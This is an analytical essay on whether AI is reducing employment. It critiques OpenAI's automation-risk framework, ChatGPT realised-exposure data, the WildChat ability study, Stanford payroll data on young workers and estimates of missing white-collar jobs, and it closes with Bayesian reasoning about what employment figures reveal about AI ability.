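Richmond says these shares are not forecasts of job losses. The 18 percent figure also leaves out many jobs that could disappear, because employment may fall in the second group too, and the two groups together make up 42 percent of jobs. If each lawyer can handle twice as many cases and clients bring only slightly more, firms will need fewer lawyers even though every case still needs one.

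Whether demand grows enough to offset the labour saved depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If AI reduces the labour needed per unit of a service by 10 percent and the price also falls by 10 percent, an elasticity of 1.5 raises sales by 15 percent and employment by 3.5 percent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 5.5 percent. If wages are only half the cost of the service, the price falls by 5 percent, and employment drops by about 3 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5.

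Richmond had no measured elasticities for most occupations and used a version of GPT-5.4 to estimate them. Richmond also used it to judge whether each occupation needs a person for physical, legal or personal reasons. Richmond considers the elasticities largely consistent with published research, but the estimates for teachers are 0.3 to 0.45, while one study in Wisconsin found 0.72. Software developers are also hard to classify, because Richmond's report lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which suggests growth, while OpenAI's post gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise.

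OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since governments are less likely to restrict a product that mostly reorganises work than one that eliminates it. The framework is still more useful than exposure alone, because it explains why a court reporter and a data-entry clerk might have different prospects. But its percentages depend on judgments by OpenAI's own model, so the 18 percent is an estimate rather than a measurement.

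### What people use AI for

Richmond compared each group's exposed work with work-related ChatGPT conversations from the second half of 2025. The table gives each group's exposure and its "realised exposure", an estimate of how much of the exposed work appears in those conversations. The last column divides realised exposure by exposure.

| Group | Exposure | Realised exposure | Realised part of exposure |
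|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Will reorganise | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

OpenAI calculates realised exposure by comparing a task's share of ChatGPT conversations with the share one would expect from the working time people spend on it. A task with half its expected share counts as half realised, even if people do nearly all of it themselves. A realised exposure of 23.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT does 23.8 percent of the work. If everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for every task, the shares would stay the same, so OpenAI plans to keep the present level as a baseline for measuring growth.

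Richmond takes the gaps between the two kinds of exposure as support for the framework. The last column suggests a simpler reading, that use is highest in the high-risk group mainly because more of its work is exposed. The realised share of exposed work is 26 percent in that group and 22 percent in the group that needs people most, a small difference for a framework in which the need for a person is so important.

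The data also come only from consumer accounts, so they exclude agents that firms have built into their own systems. OpenAI doesn't know what jobs these users have, so an engineer's request for a draft contract would count as use of AI in legal work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examined a sample of work messages from users who had given their role. It found that 61.5 percent concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8 percent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned tasks from another. About 44 percent of the messages about a particular occupation's tasks therefore came from people outside that occupation.

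In Epoch AI's survey *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7 percent. This is evidence that AI has replaced human work on some tasks, but the people who did those tasks may have moved on to other work.

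Somerstep and colleagues tried to measure AI use and ability on the same scale. They measured use with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people given free access to it. An AI model judged 789,768 of the English conversations to be related to work, and the researchers matched 668,380 of those to O\*NET tasks. Use was concentrated in the arts, business, finance, computing and science. Among white-collar fields, law had the lowest use. Only 0.4 percent of occupations showed use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in an earlier index by Anthropic.

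In a test of ability, the Chinese model Kimi-k2.5 attempted almost 5,000 invented work requests from nine occupations, each requiring several simulated tools. It made about 60 percent of the necessary tool calls correctly. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended procedure and 3.7 for basing its statements on what the tools had returned. Few attempts scored well on every measure. When a simulated user helped, the model completed more of the procedure but made more tool-call errors and more unsupported statements.

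Somerstep and colleagues conclude that agents can do more than people currently use them for. That is plausible, but their comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The conversations involved ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini, all older than Kimi-k2.5, so they compare past use with the abilities of a newer model. They also counted a task as in use only if it appeared at least four times, and more tasks would have met that threshold in a larger collection of conversations.

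The ability scores have problems too. The AI model Kimi wrote the requests and simulated both the tools and the user. An AI judge then graded the results, and AI judges have been far too generous when grading whole projects. The research received a gift from OpenAI, but the team published its code and used public conversations, so others can check the index, which they cannot do with OpenAI's own figures.

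### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Employment data measure the last step, whether firms employ fewer people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), updated in August, includes the Canaries Dashboard, which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupations the researchers could identify. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure to AI, divides them into five groups and compares the groups' employment growth since that month.

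| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% a year | +1.1% a year |
| Ages 22 to 25 | +2.0% a year | −3.8% a year |

By April 2026, employment of young workers had fallen by about 12 percent in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 7 percent in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell substantially, while the number of young home health aides grew. Young workers also did worse in occupations where people tend to delegate whole tasks to AI, but the lab found no such pattern where people tend to work with AI. We would expect these results if AI were replacing beginners, but other differences between occupations could also produce them.

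Remote work is one possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since many jobs that a chatbot can help with can also be done from home. The lab reports that Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a similar fall that exposure to remote work could explain. The original study behind the dashboard, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, still found its pattern after controlling for remote work and interest rates and excluding technology companies. Other research suggests that some of the decline in early-career hiring may have begun before ChatGPT.

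The sample could also mislead because it leaves out any firm that opened, closed or changed payroll provider during the five years. If young programmers are joining start-ups instead of older companies, their jobs disappear from the data even though they are still working.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not should give a clearer answer, but the studies the lab cites disagree. In US data, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern across the economy but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a process around an agent, which may explain part of the difference.

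Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale (2026) used the government's monthly household survey and found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment. A follow-up that adjusted for other differences between occupations found none. These results are compatible with Stanford's because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the dashboard's sample. If they worked in the most exposed occupations as often as everyone else, a 12 percent fall in their employment in those occupations would reduce total employment by only about a third of 1 percent.

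Richmond's unemployment figures show no sign of an effect from AI either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in high-risk jobs and by 0.6 points in jobs with less immediate change. But Richmond classified unemployed people by their last occupation. This excludes graduates who have never had a job, so the measure would miss many of the people whom a fall in entry-level hiring affects most.

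### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US produced a larger estimate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two organisations extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in US white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, there would now be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so roughly half of the shortfall is jobs that once existed and the rest is growth that never happened. Employers mostly stopped hiring rather than dismissing people.

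In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the wider economy. This difference fits the Stanford data on young workers and is better evidence for an effect of AI than the total of 1.5 million, which depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old pace.

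The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, and the timing supports these explanations. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. AI may explain more of the later decline, but it can't explain the start, because firms could not have automated much office work by then. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have cost more to use on GDPval's tasks than an expert working alone, once review and rework are included.

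Output in these industries kept growing as employment fell, so each worker produced more. AI could have caused that, but so could firms cutting staff they had never needed. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers were probably cutting costs because they expected gains from AI, in which case AI would be a cause of the lost jobs even though it hadn't done any of the work.

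RAISE US began with more than $500 million for training and education, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to AP (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, sits on its advisory board. A group that prepares workers for AI has a reason to look for early signs of disruption, though these ties don't make the figures wrong.

The Stanford lab also tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the whole US economy. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two with strong evidence is the rising share of income that goes to capital, which Nilsson's cost argument predicts. But that share was rising long before language models, and growth in total factor productivity, a common measure of the economy's efficiency, has stayed close to its recent level.

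### Employment as evidence of ability

Nilsson's test concerns only what machines could do, so these employment figures aren't scores on it. They could still be indirect evidence, because if machines can do a clerk's job, firms should eventually employ fewer clerks. But the number of clerks can also fall because of interest rates, and it can stay the same for years even after machines can do the job, while firms connect their software and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

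Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can do clerks' work. Suppose also that clerks' employment has a 30 percent chance of falling noticeably within two years if AI can do the work, and a 20 percent chance of falling that much for other reasons if it cannot. Seeing the fall should raise the person's estimate that AI can do the work only from 50 percent to 60 percent, and seeing no fall should lower it only to about 47 percent.

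The longer employment in an occupation goes without falling, the stronger the evidence that AI cannot do the work. The chance of a fall within ten years might be 90 percent if AI can do the work and 40 percent if it cannot. If employment did not fall in that time, an initial estimate of 50 percent that AI can do the work would drop to about 14 percent. This reasoning would not apply to court reporters, because a legal requirement could keep them employed however good the machines become.

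Watching machines do the work is much stronger evidence than counting jobs. When a Waymo car carries a passenger across a city, it has done that piece of a driver's job, even if the number of taxi drivers hasn't changed. A firm that gives an agent all of a clerk's duties for a year and remains satisfied has run a better test of ability than any benchmark, because the trial includes the interruptions and unwritten duties that benchmarks leave out. Payroll data can't identify such a firm, because they show only that it has one fewer clerk. A machine may be doing the work, the remaining staff may be sharing it, or the firm may have stopped doing it.
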